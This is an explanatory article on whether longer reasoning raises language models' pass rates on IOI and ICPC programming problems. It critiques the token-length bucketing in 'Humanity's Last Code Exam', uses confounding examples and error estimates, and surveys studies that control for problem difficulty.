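# Test-time scaling on Olympiad-level programming problems: does more reasoning keep raising pass rates?

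## Contest problems, pass rates and thinking time

Test-time scaling means improving a trained language model's answers by using more computation on each question. This computation is usually called test-time compute and measured in tokens, which are chunks of text about the length of a short word. A model can write out its reasoning at length before it answers, attempt the same question many times, or revise a failed attempt. Competitive programming has become one of the main places to measure how much this helps, because a machine can judge the answers and models were long unable to solve the hardest problems.

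Those problems come from two contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for secondary-school students and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams. Models solve more of these problems when they use more compute. It is less clear how regular that relationship is and where it weakens, partly because both "solving" a problem and the amount of compute used can be defined in different ways.

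### What a problem asks for

A contest problem asks for a program that performs a task correctly and fast on any permitted input. In *Triple Peaks*, from IOI 2025, a mountain range is a row of N peaks, numbered from 0, each with a whole-number height. Three peaks form a valid triple if their heights are the same numbers, in any order, as the three distances between them along the row. The program must count the valid triples. For the heights 4, 1, 4, 3, 2, 6, 1, the answer is 3. One of these triples is at positions 1, 3 and 4, where the heights are 1, 3 and 2 and the distances between the peaks are 2, 3 and 1.

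Anyone who can program can do this for seven peaks by checking every triple. But N can reach 200,000, which makes about 1.3 quadrillion triples, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 15 days. A better method picks two peaks and works out where the third could stand, since the two heights and the distance leave only a few candidates, but there are still 20 billion pairs to check. A full solution requires seeing that the one hard case is equivalent to counting triangles in a network with N links, which takes roughly N√N steps, or about 90 million. The finished program is short. Most of the work is in finding that equivalence, and longer reasoning might help there.

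### How the judges score it

IOI contestants work alone, with five hours for three problems on each of two days. Under the 2026 IOI rules, the grading system runs each program on hidden test cases, within time and memory limits. The limits are generous, for example double what the expected solution needs, so they mostly test the quality of the method rather than the tidiness of the code.

Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, many of which add constraints that make the problem easier. The counting part of *Triple Peaks* is worth 70 points: 8 for ranges of at most 100 peaks, 10 for at most 2,000, and so on, with the last 19 requiring the full 200,000. The other 30 points are for a separate task, building ranges that contain many such triples. A contestant who simply checks every triple therefore still earns at least 8 points.

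A program's score on a subtask is its score on the worst test case, so a single failure can reduce it to zero. Across submissions, contestants keep their best score for each subtask. In the rules' example, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, a second earns 0 and 40, and the contestant ends with 70. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem. After each attempt they see the score for every subtask and, for any subtask without full marks, the type of failure on one of its worst tests, but they never see the test data. These rules suit a language model fairly well, because it can submit different programs for different subtasks and use the scores to see which subtasks still lack points.

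Under ICPC rules, each team of three at the World Finals shares one computer for five hours, and the judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. A rejection comes with a short reason, such as "wrong answer" or "time-limit exceeded". The problem page of the ICPC (2025) finals sets a time limit for each test run and allows 2 GB of memory. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved and then by total time, with 20 minutes added for each rejected attempt at a problem they later solve.

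On the final scoreboard of the ICPC (2025) finals, for example, St. Petersburg State University placed first with 11 of the 12 problems solved and a total time of 1,478 minutes. Its total was the sum of the times when the judges accepted its programs (1,278 minutes) and a penalty of 200 minutes for ten rejections. The University of Tokyo had a much lower total, 1,116 minutes, but came second because it had solved 10 problems.

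Gold medals go to roughly the top twelfth of IOI contestants and to the top four ICPC teams.

### Pass rates and reasoning models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard measure, pass@1, averages this out. If a model writes five programs for a problem and three of them pass, the problem contributes 60%, and pass@1 is the mean over all problems. (A related measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.)

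The definition fits the ICPC without adjustment, but the IOI awards partial credit, and studies must decide how to count it. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark built from both contests, counts any IOI score below 100 as a failure. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) instead reports Score@1, the average number of points that a single attempt earns. A program that solved every subtask of *Triple Peaks* except the last, worth 19 points, would get 0% under the first method and 81% under the second. IOI percentages from different studies are therefore often not comparable, even for the same model on the same problems.

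Models also differ in how much they write before answering. Developers train reasoning models, usually by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long reasoning trace before the program. Non-reasoning models write little or no such text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, compared it with the non-reasoning model GPT-4o in simulated contests from the website Codeforces. GPT-4o earned a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of human competitors, and o1 earned 1,673, in the 89th. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of thinking time, because o1 was also trained differently.

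### Four ways to spend more

The simplest way to use more compute is to write a longer reasoning trace. No one chooses the trace's length, and a model may write 10,000 tokens on one attempt and 40,000 on another under identical settings.

When a user or experimenter raises the effort setting, the model starts with a larger reasoning budget and usually produces longer traces. Comparing accuracy across settings measures the effect of that change. Traces can also run long when the setting stays the same, but this may only be a sign that the model was struggling. The two cases are easy to confuse on a graph because both plot accuracy against tokens.

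Taking more samples means making many independent attempts at the same problem, then choosing among them. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI researchers sampled 1,024 answers from the company's o3 model for each IOI 2024 problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. The GenCluster method, from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), clusters candidate programs by behavior, ranks the clusters, and takes submissions from them in turn.

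More rounds of correction give the model more feedback. In the GenCorrect procedure of Ficek and colleagues, a model writes up to 200 programs, the system submits ten of them, and their scores go into the prompt for the next round. Five rounds use all 50 submissions that the IOI allows.

Working systems combine long reasoning traces with repeated sampling. The o3 run generated a thousand samples with long traces and chose among the answers by the compute spent on each, so it is hard to tell from its total compute how much each method contributed. The two methods also differ in elapsed time, which matters in a five-hour contest. A thousand samples can run in parallel on enough hardware, while the tokens of one trace must be generated one after another.

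### The scaling claim

The claim that accuracy rises regularly with test-time compute goes back to two scatter plots that OpenAI published with o1 on September 12, 2024. They showed pass@1 on the AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, against training compute in one plot and test-time compute in the other. Accuracy rose steadily in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor.

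Written as a formula, a straight line on such a chart is

accuracy = a + b · log₂(tokens)

where b is the number of percentage points gained with each doubling of tokens, and a fixes the height of the line. Take an invented model that solves 20% of problems with 4,000 tokens each and gains 5 points per doubling. It would solve 25% with 8,000 tokens and 30% with 16,000. The first 5 points cost 4,000 extra tokens per problem and the next 5 cost 8,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* draws attention to this feature of the o1 plots: they look like healthy, steady progress, but the cost of each further step grows exponentially. ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle benchmark for AI systems, had a taste of the bill. Its o1 run on 400 public puzzles took 70 hours, against 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

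The line can at best describe the middle of a curve that has to bend at both ends. The invented model would reach 100% after sixteen doublings, at about 262 million tokens per problem, and 105% after the seventeenth. It would score zero at 250 tokens and below zero with fewer.

The straight stretch may arise because each problem needs some minimum amount of reasoning, and these minimums are spread evenly across the doublings. Each doubling then lets the model solve the same number of new problems. The minimums need not be spread this evenly, and if the model would fail some problems at any length, the line levels off below 100%.

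"Levelling off" can mean flattening, a plateau or a ceiling. Flattening is a fall in b, for example when a doubling that used to add 5 points adds only 2. Shrinking returns per token are not enough to count as flattening, since a straight log-linear trend also has them. On a plateau, more compute spent in the same way brings no measurable gain, though another method still might. Ficek and colleagues reached a plateau on the 2025 ICPC problems, where their larger model averaged 9.0 solved after one round of GenCorrect, 9.6 after two and still 9.6 after five. A ceiling is the highest score that the test or the method permits. The ICPC test's ceiling was 12 problems, but a method can impose a lower one. If a token limit cuts off every answer to a fifth of the problems, the score cannot exceed 80%, however many samples are drawn.

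### The s1 experiment

OpenAI did not explain how it had varied o1's compute, and other groups tried to reproduce the curve. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would work. In January 2025 they trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for 26 minutes on 1,000 mostly mathematical questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. They then controlled how long it thought with a method they called budget forcing. To shorten a trace, they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, which made it answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen one, they suppressed that marker whenever the model was about to stop and added the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work and sometimes corrected a mistake.

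Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose as the model was allowed to think longer, from 50% when it stopped by itself to 57% when it was forced to continue. The gains had leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once, set a harder limit. When the team instead lengthened traces with a prompt that allowed up to 512 reasoning steps, the model overran the window on 12 of the 30 questions and accuracy dropped sharply.

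The exam has only 30 questions, so a rise from 50% to 57% means 17 correct answers instead of 15. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two versions of their training data on the same exam, their 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 percentage points. The general rise from very short traces to long ones is far too big to be noise, but the last few points, gained by making the model continue past where it would naturally stop, are much less certain.

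A side experiment in the same paper may be the more useful warning. The team drew answers repeatedly until one fit under a given limit, instead of forcing the length, and accuracy fell as the limit rose. They guess that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, and long ones from attempts that went wrong and had to backtrack. So for the same model on the same exam, accuracy rose with more tokens when the team forced the length but fell when they resampled to fit the limit.

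Both o1 and s1 are now outdated. In 2026, a system run by Ficek and colleagues scored 535.4 out of 600 points on the new IOI problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The two early curves also came from mathematics. OpenAI's announcement included IOI results, but they showed the effect of more submissions, not longer reasoning. A version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points on the 2024 problems with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 with 10,000.

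## The 2025 study that grouped answers by token count

In June 2025 Xiangyang Li, Xiaopeng Li and eight colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab looked for scaling curves like those of o1 and s1 in contest programming, where they knew of little earlier work apart from OpenAI's. Their paper, *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, mainly presents a benchmark, and the scaling analysis takes up only about a page. In it they make the strong claim that accuracy on ICPC World Finals problems rises with answer length for every kind of model, with no sign yet of a limit.

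### The problems and the test conditions

The benchmark has 146 problems from the ICPC World Finals of 2011 to 2023 and 89 from the IOIs of 2010 to 2024, although the yearly IOI counts in the appendix add up to 90. The team copied the ICPC problem statements by hand from PDF files, had ChatGPT tidy the formatting, and collected the official test cases. They dropped problems with missing or corrupted tests, which left only five from 2018. They also dropped ICPC problems in which the program has to interact with the judge and IOI tasks that ask for output files instead of a program.

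The team tested twelve models, six of them reasoning models, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini at high effort and otherwise kept the default settings. Each model wrote five answers per problem, or 730 answers for the ICPC and 445 for the IOI.

For ICPC problems, the team prompted the models to write Python and ran each program with a 30-second time limit and no memory limit. Real finals are stricter about memory, so a program that uses too much could pass here and fail in the contest. The generous time limit is easier to justify because Python runs slowly. For most IOI problems, the models wrote C++, and a bot submitted their programs to a copy of the IOI judge on Codeforces, which took about three minutes per problem.

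Nearly all these problems had been public for years, so the models may have seen solutions in training. The team knew of this risk and kept the 2024 ICPC problems, whose official tests were unreleased, for a private leaderboard. o4-mini did better on older ICPC problems, finding at least one correct answer for 38 of the 72 from 2011 to 2016 but only 26 of the 74 from 2017 to 2023. Memorized solutions could explain this difference, but so could harder problems in recent years.

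### Scores in mid-2025

o4-mini had the highest pass@1 on the ICPC problems, 25.21%, or 184 correct answers out of 730. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 17.40% and o3-mini with 13.42%. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, reached 6.16%. These scores are history now, and current systems do far better on problems of this kind.

IOI scores were much lower, with o3-mini highest at 8.26% and o4-mini at 6.48%. The team suspects that developers train reasoning models mostly on programs that read input and print output, whereas an IOI program usually supplies functions for the grader to call. The all-or-nothing scoring must also have lowered the scores. When the best of five answers counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 292 points on the 2021 IOI problems, just above that year's silver threshold of 289, but its pass@1 over all the IOI problems was 5.39%.

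The paper is inconsistent about o4-mini's overall average, which is 15.1% in the introduction and conclusion, 15.9% in the abstract and 15.85% in the results table. The table is right, since 15.85% is the mean of the two contest rates. That mean gives the smaller IOI set equal weight, and the rate over all 235 problems is about 18%. The paper's list of models also has o1 where the results have o4-mini.

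The number of answers is also a little uncertain. With exactly five per problem, pass@5 is just the share of problems with at least one correct answer, so it has to correspond to a whole number of problems. On the ICPC problems it does for all six reasoning models. For the non-reasoning models it does not: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 5.04% would be 7.4 problems out of 146. The team probably drew more than five answers from these cheaper models. (On the IOI problems, the figures for o3-mini and o4-mini fit a total of 88 problems but not 89, so one problem may be missing from their scores.)

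### How the grouping worked

The team used only the ICPC answers for the scaling analysis. For each model, they grouped the answers by token count, calculated each group's pass@1, and plotted it against the group's average number of output tokens. This gave twelve small charts, divided into reasoning and non-reasoning models. The team does not explain why they left out the IOI, but there would have been little to plot, since o4-mini had about 29 correct IOI answers and GPT-4o mini had none.

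The paper describes the method in a single sentence. Neither the paper nor the front page of its code repository gives the boundaries between groups or the number of answers in each. The group values appear only as points on the charts. The table below gives the lowest and highest labels on each chart's axes, beside the model's overall scores. Points can lie slightly outside the range of these labels.

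| Model | Output tokens on chart | Pass@1 on chart | Overall ICPC pass@1 | Overall IOI pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 590–650 | 2–4% | 2.74% | 0.67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 620–700 | 2–3% | 0.96% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | 630–690 | 2–3% | 1.99% | 0.45% |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 700–850 | 2–4% | 1.91% | 0.45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 700–900 | 4–5% | 3.84% | 1.12% |
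| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1,500–1,900 | 6–8% | 6.16% | 0.90% |
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 1,800–2,600 | 6–8% | 4.25% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini (high) | 5,500–7,500 | 30–45% | 25.21% | 6.48% |
| o1-mini | 8,000–13,000 | 5–15% | 10.55% | 2.34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13,500–16,000 | 8–14% | 8.08% | 2.23% |
| o3-mini (high) | 18,000–22,000 | 30–40% | 13.42% | 8.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26,000–29,000 | 20–30% | 17.40% | 5.39% |

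### Narrow ranges and missing answers

The token ranges are narrow. The widest, o1-mini's, runs from 8,000 to 13,000 tokens, and no chart covers a full doubling. Over ranges this narrow, a log-linear trend looks almost the same as a linear one. The charts can therefore show whether accuracy rises with length, but not whether the rise is log-linear, which is what people usually mean by a test-time scaling law.

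Individual answers ought to vary much more than this. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says its models may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. If the team had sorted all of a model's answers by length, the shortest and longest groups should have been far apart. Perhaps the charts leave out the extremes, or the team formed the groups in a way that their one-sentence description doesn't explain.

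The pass rates for two of the models are also odd. If every answer belongs to a group, the group rates, weighted by size, must average out to the model's overall rate. The overall rate for o3-mini is 13.42%, but the lowest label on its chart is 30% and the labels are 10 points apart. That leaves no room for a group at 20% or below, so the group rates cannot average out to 13.42%. The chart for o4-mini has a milder form of the same problem, with labels from 30% to 45% and an overall rate of 25.21%. For o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the overall rate falls within the chart's range.

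So either some of o3-mini's answers are missing from its chart, or the chart plots something other than the pass@1 in the results table. If answers are missing, they must have passed less often than the ones on the chart. If they are mostly very long answers that failed, the full curve would turn down where the chart ends. If they are short answers that failed, the full curve would rise even more steeply than the chart does. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell which of these is true.

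### Whether the counts include hidden reasoning

The paper labels its horizontal axes "average output tokens" and does not specify whether this includes hidden reasoning. OpenAI does not show users its models' reasoning text, so a count based on the returned text would include only the final answer. However, OpenAI and OpenRouter do report the number of hidden reasoning tokens, and both OpenAI's guide and OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* treat them as output tokens for billing.

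The token count for o3-mini almost certainly includes its reasoning. Its chart is centered on 20,000 tokens, far more than a Python solution to a contest problem could plausibly take up. The non-reasoning models needed only about 600 to 1,900 tokens for a program and a short explanation.

The team's bills for running the experiments are consistent with this, at $239.70 for o3-mini and $77.90 for o4-mini. The software developer Simon Willison reported when o4-mini came out that both models cost $4.40 per million output tokens. If the bills cover only the 1,175 answers to contest problems, that price implies at most 46,000 tokens per answer from o3-mini and 15,000 from o4-mini.

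Those figures are about twice what the charts show. This may be because the bills also cover a second experiment, in which models judged whether programs were correct, or because the longest answers are missing from the charts. The bills themselves may also be inexact, since the $118.44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking is exactly three times the $39.48 for the same model without it.

### The two conclusions

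The team concluded that the test-time scaling law holds for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In their account, extended reasoning helps models solve hard problems, and models use the extra computation to refine their solutions and correct mistakes.

That account does not fit the non-reasoning models well. The labels on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chart span 60 tokens, which is a few lines of code or a couple of sentences of explanation. An answer that much longer might handle one more special case, but it is little evidence that the model reasoned for longer. The low scores also make each group's rate very sensitive to chance, because so few correct answers are divided among several groups. GPT-4o mini's 0.96% amounts to seven correct answers in every 730.

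The explanation is more plausible for reasoning models, but the analysis does not test it. The team compared answers that happened to be long with ones that happened to be short, without making any model think for longer, and the two groups may come from different problems.

They also concluded that the law has not reached its limit, because pass@1 was still rising with length even for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are less certain of this in the discussion, where they write that "we have likely not reached the ceiling", than in the conclusion, where they write that the analysis "confirms" that models have not reached it.

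The evidence better supports the cautious version. Each chart ends at a point set by how much the model wrote, which for o4-mini is about 7,500 tokens, although OpenAI's *o4-mini* page lists a maximum output of 100,000. If the chart is sound, a curve still rising at 7,500 tokens rules out an earlier plateau, but it doesn't show what would happen at 15,000 or 50,000.

### Better scores with fewer tokens

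The same page of the paper reports a result that fits poorly with the scaling claim. o4-mini used about two-thirds fewer tokens than o3-mini, yet its pass@1 on the ICPC problems was nearly twice as high, 25.21% against 13.42%. The charts and the bills both show a reduction of this size. o4-mini therefore needed only about a sixth as many tokens for each correct ICPC answer.

The team found this surprising and took it as encouragement to keep improving test-time scaling. Since o4-mini was a newer model with different training, the result is consistent with the idea that a given model does better when it reasons for longer. But it shows that better training can raise accuracy while reducing the computation per answer, and that token count is a poor guide to which of two models will score higher. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer answers than o1-mini but solved fewer ICPC problems.

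o4-mini's advantage did not hold for pass@1 on the IOI problems, where it scored 6.48% against o3-mini's 8.26%. When each model had five attempts, o4-mini scored higher, at 14.77% against 10.23%.

Reasoning made less difference in a comparison within one model family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4.25% of the ICPC problems with thinking on and 3.84% with it off, while its IOI score was zero with thinking on and 1.12% with it off. The team suggests that Anthropic had optimized the model for everyday software engineering rather than contest problems. Another possible reason is that the model may not have thought for very long. Its highest labeled token count on the chart is 2,600, not far above the 1,900 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that outscored it in both contests.

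## What grouping answers by length can and cannot show

The charts in *Humanity's Last Code Exam* show how often answers of a given length were correct, but not whether a model would solve more problems if it thought longer. Sicker patients stay in hospital longer, so patients who stay three weeks die more often than those who stay one night, but sending everyone home after one night would not save lives. Similarly, an answer may be long because the problem was hard, an early idea failed, or the program needed many lines, and each of these also affects whether the answer is right.

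Token-length bucketing estimates P(correct | length = L), the share of correct answers among those that happened to have length L. The scaling claim is about P(correct | length set to L), the share that would be correct if someone made the model write that much on every problem. The two generally match only when no factor influences both length and correctness. Such a factor, called a confounder, can make longer reasoning look more or less helpful than it is.

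### Two invented models

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at easy problems and 100 at hard ones, and longer reasoning raises its pass rate by 10 percentage points on both. The model usually reasons longer when a problem is hard.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 64 of 80 correct (80%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| Hard problems | 1 of 20 correct (5%) | 12 of 80 correct (15%) |
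| **Whole bucket** | **65 of 100 (65%)** | **30 of 100 (30%)** |

In the bottom row, the short bucket has more than twice the pass rate of the long bucket. It does better only because it consists mostly of easy problems, so the gap doesn't show that long reasoning lowers the pass rate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Now suppose that answer length has no effect on a model's pass rate. On problems where the model has a promising approach, it keeps working, and it passes 40% of them at any length. On problems where it has none, it usually stops early, and it passes 5%.

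| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Promising problems | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 32 of 80 correct (40%) |
| Unpromising problems | 4 of 80 correct (5%) | 1 of 20 correct (5%) |
| **Whole bucket** | **12 of 100 (12%)** | **33 of 100 (33%)** |

If the long answers had twice as many tokens as the short ones, this would look like a gain of 21 points per doubling, even though the true gain is zero. Collecting more answers would not correct this, since a million attempts in the same proportions would give the same two percentages.

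### Which way each bias pushes

Differences in difficulty usually pull the curve down, as they do for the first invented model. *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 790 problems from three contest websites and submitted the programs to the sites' own judges. For most models, reasoning was about 30% longer on medium problems than on easy ones, and another 15% longer on hard ones. For reasoning models the increases were about 60% and 15%, so their traces were about 84% longer on hard problems than on easy ones. The pass@1 of the best model, QwQ-32B-Preview, fell from 40.66% on easy problems to 2.62% on medium and zero on hard.

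Sorting QwQ's answers by length would therefore tend to put the correct ones in the shorter groups, regardless of how extra thinking affected any single problem. The ICPC problems in *Humanity's Last Code Exam* are all hard, but some are harder than others. Even in the paper's chart with the widest range of lengths, length increases by only about 60%, so fairly modest differences in difficulty could move an answer from one end to the other. Memorized solutions would also tilt the curve downward as length increases, since a model that recalls an answer can be both brief and correct.

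A model that gives up early on hard problems pushes the curve up. Yang and colleagues suspected that their models did this, because the models wrote only 15% more text on much harder problems. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in two small models by asking each question in the mathematics benchmark MATH ten times. DeepScaleR wrote an average of 6,646 tokens on questions that it sometimes solved but the other model never did, and only 5,846 on questions that neither ever solved. The other model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote more on the questions that neither solved, so the habit varies from model to model.

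*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) found that o3-mini's token use did not rise steadily with problem size. O3-mini also failed all five attempts at 103 of the 146 ICPC problems. If it cut its reasoning short on many of those problems, the groups of shorter answers in the ICPC charts would contain many failures.

Truncation lowers the pass rate of the longest group, because answers that reach the token limit are the longest possible and normally count as failures. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured how often seven fairly small open models reached a 32,000-token limit on several coding benchmarks, including two made up of contest problems, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the answers reached the limit before the model had begun its final program.

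Twist and colleagues found repetitive loops in 94% of the traces that ran out of tokens. Among traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer, 99% had no loop. A group of very long traces can therefore mix sustained reasoning with repetition, and its pass rate depends heavily on the proportions. Truncation became much rarer as the Qwen3 models in the study grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, so it may be less of a problem for larger models.

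Leaving unfinished answers out of the analysis instead raises the pass rate of long answers, because the only ones counted are those that reached a conclusion. This is one possible explanation for the oddly high pass rates on o3-mini's ICPC chart.

Counting program text as reasoning can make reasoning look more or less helpful than it is. Most of a non-reasoning model's output is the program and its explanation. A brute-force program is short and usually too slow, while a full solution often takes more lines, so the pass rate can rise with length even if the model reasons no more. But longer programs also have more places for bugs, which can lower the pass rate on problems that need them.

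Reasoning models have less of this problem because their traces are much longer than their programs. In one test that Twist and colleagues used, the model only has to find an input that makes a short function return a given value, yet several models often used all 32,000 tokens. Researchers who can see the trace can avoid the problem by counting its tokens separately.

Pooling results from different models also obscures the effect of answer length. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* charts each model separately, but comparing the charts reintroduces the problem. For example, o3-mini wrote about thirty times as many tokens as GPT-4o and solved far more ICPC problems, but it also wrote more than o4-mini and solved fewer. The models also differ in training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of thinking time.

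Several of these biases can operate at once. *PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) plots tokens against scores on single-player puzzles and finds a rising trend for DeepSeek-R1 and a flat or falling one for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. It interprets R1's trend as a sign of effective test-time scaling. R1 wrote more on the harder versions of the puzzles, where it scored lower, and this should have pulled its curve down, so the upward trend may reflect a real benefit. But the chart mixes different puzzles, and R1 may write more on the kinds it is good at, which would also make the trend rise.

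The same uncertainty applies to the ICPC charts. If difficulty were the only bias, their upward slopes would understate the benefit of longer reasoning. But models giving up early, or failures missing from the data, could produce the same slopes even if longer reasoning had no benefit.

### How much could be chance

If the team divided each model's 730 ICPC answers into five equal groups, each group had 146 answers. At a true pass rate of 25%, the standard error of a group's measured rate is

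√(0.25 × 0.75 / 146) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of 5.1 points, so they would have to differ by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

This calculation treats all 730 answers as independent, but answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. o4-mini solved 43.84% of the problems at least once in five attempts. It would have solved about 77% if it had a 25.21% chance on every problem. The rate was lower because it solved some problems fairly often and failed others every time. Under the beta-binomial, a simple statistical model of this clustering, the correlation between two answers to the same problem is about 0.56.

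If the results are meant to generalize beyond these 146 problems, the correlation multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 0.56(m − 1)), where m is the number of answers each problem contributes to a group. The standard error is about 4.5 points with two answers per problem and about 6.5 points with all five in the same group.

By this standard, some of the charts show little more than noise. The labels on DeepSeek-R1's chart run from 8% to 14%, a gap of 1.6 standard errors even if the answers were independent. The 15-point gap on o4-mini's chart is harder to dismiss, since it is 2.7 standard errors, or about two with moderate clustering. A steady rise across all the groups, or a rise for many models, would be stronger evidence than the gap between the two end groups. But every model answered the same 146 problems, so a shared bias could also make the charts agree.

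The weakest models give too few correct answers for this grouping to show much. GPT-4o mini has about seven, an average of 1.4 per group, and one more would raise a group's pass rate by 0.7 points. Even if length made no difference, there would be a 38% chance that the group with its longest answers contained more correct ones than the group with its shortest.

### Studies that control for difficulty

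Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (February 2025) tried to control for difficulty statistically in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*. They gave o1-mini and o3-mini 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, sorted the problems into four difficulty tiers, and estimated how accuracy changed with reasoning tokens among problems of the same tier and branch of mathematics. For each additional 1,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

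Four tiers control for difficulty only coarsely, because each contains many problems, and the harder ones within a tier can still lead to both longer traces and more failures. Ballon and colleagues suggested that models may reason more on problems they cannot solve, and also that a longer chain of reasoning may have more chances to go wrong, but their regression cannot separate the two explanations.

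In the same data, o3-mini used more than twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium effort and was right about 4 percentage points more often. Within each setting, though, longer answers were right less often. A researcher who saw only the results grouped by length would have concluded that o3-mini should think less, even though it did better at high effort.

o1-mini and o3-mini also appear in *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, where their curves rise with length. The reversal might come from the subject or from the mix of problems. The mathematics problems ranged widely in difficulty, so long traces could mark the hard ones, whereas the ICPC problems were nearly all hard for these models, which leaves more room for giving up early. The answers that seem to be missing from o3-mini's ICPC chart could also account for part of it.

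Other studies have tried different controls. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over long texts, held input length constant and still found that longer traces were less often correct. The paper suggests that this may be partly because harder problems cause both long traces and wrong answers. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted mathematics questions by how often each of three Qwen3 models answered them correctly, and found that the link between length and accuracy depended on the difficulty group. A model's own success rate reflects how hard a question is for that model better than a human rating does, but each group still contains many different questions.

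### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and other open models answer each of nearly 1,300 mathematics and science questions five times. They ranked the five answers by length and compared all the shortest answers with all the second-shortest, and so on, so every group covered the same questions. The five answers per problem in *Humanity's Last Code Exam* would have allowed the same analysis.

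The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy differed much less and did not consistently improve with length. On harder sets, such as the AIME, accuracy sometimes fell as answers got longer. On questions with both right and wrong answers, the right ones were shorter on average for every model and dataset. The team also checked whether truncation was to blame, but raising the token limit above 16,000 helped only a little on the AIME, and the main experiment used a limit of 32,000.

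Wrong answers can be much longer than correct ones. *ShorterBetter* (2025) gave two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems. On problems where a model got some attempts right and others wrong, the wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

Some studies found that accuracy rises with length before it falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On average, accuracy rose with length and then dropped. Su and colleagues ranked ten answers to each question by length and found that accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer in two of their four combinations of model and dataset, at the fourth-shortest in one, and at the shortest in the last. However, they capped answers at 8,000 tokens,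 and wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so truncation may explain part of the drop.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made the most careful of these comparisons in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. To compare traces only with others for the same question, they subtracted the question's average length from each trace's length and did the same for correctness. For most models, shorter traces were more often right on both datasets. The link was clearest on the harder mathematics questions, while on easier ones a few DeepSeek models sometimes did better with longer traces.

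These within-question comparisons cover mathematics and science, and their findings may not hold for contest programming. For the IOI run of o3, OpenAI submitted the answers that had used the most compute on each problem, which would make little sense if the longest answers were usually wrong. A mathematics answer may be a single number that the model can reach by a short route, but a contest program has to handle every permitted input, so a longer trace may include more work on special cases. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason to test the mathematical result on code before assuming it applies there.

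### Why wrong answers run long

Even for a single problem, length is partly a result of how the attempt goes. Comparing answers to one question therefore doesn't hold all other factors constant, although Su and colleagues write that it does. As Muennighoff and colleagues suggested for s1, a trace may be long because the attempt started badly and the model had to backtrack. Such an attempt might have been even less likely to succeed if the model had stopped earlier.

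Feng and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having another model turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark those that belonged to abandoned attempts. A higher share of abandoned steps predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did, and it did so for all ten models in both mathematics and science. Length therefore seems to be partly a proxy for failed attempts.

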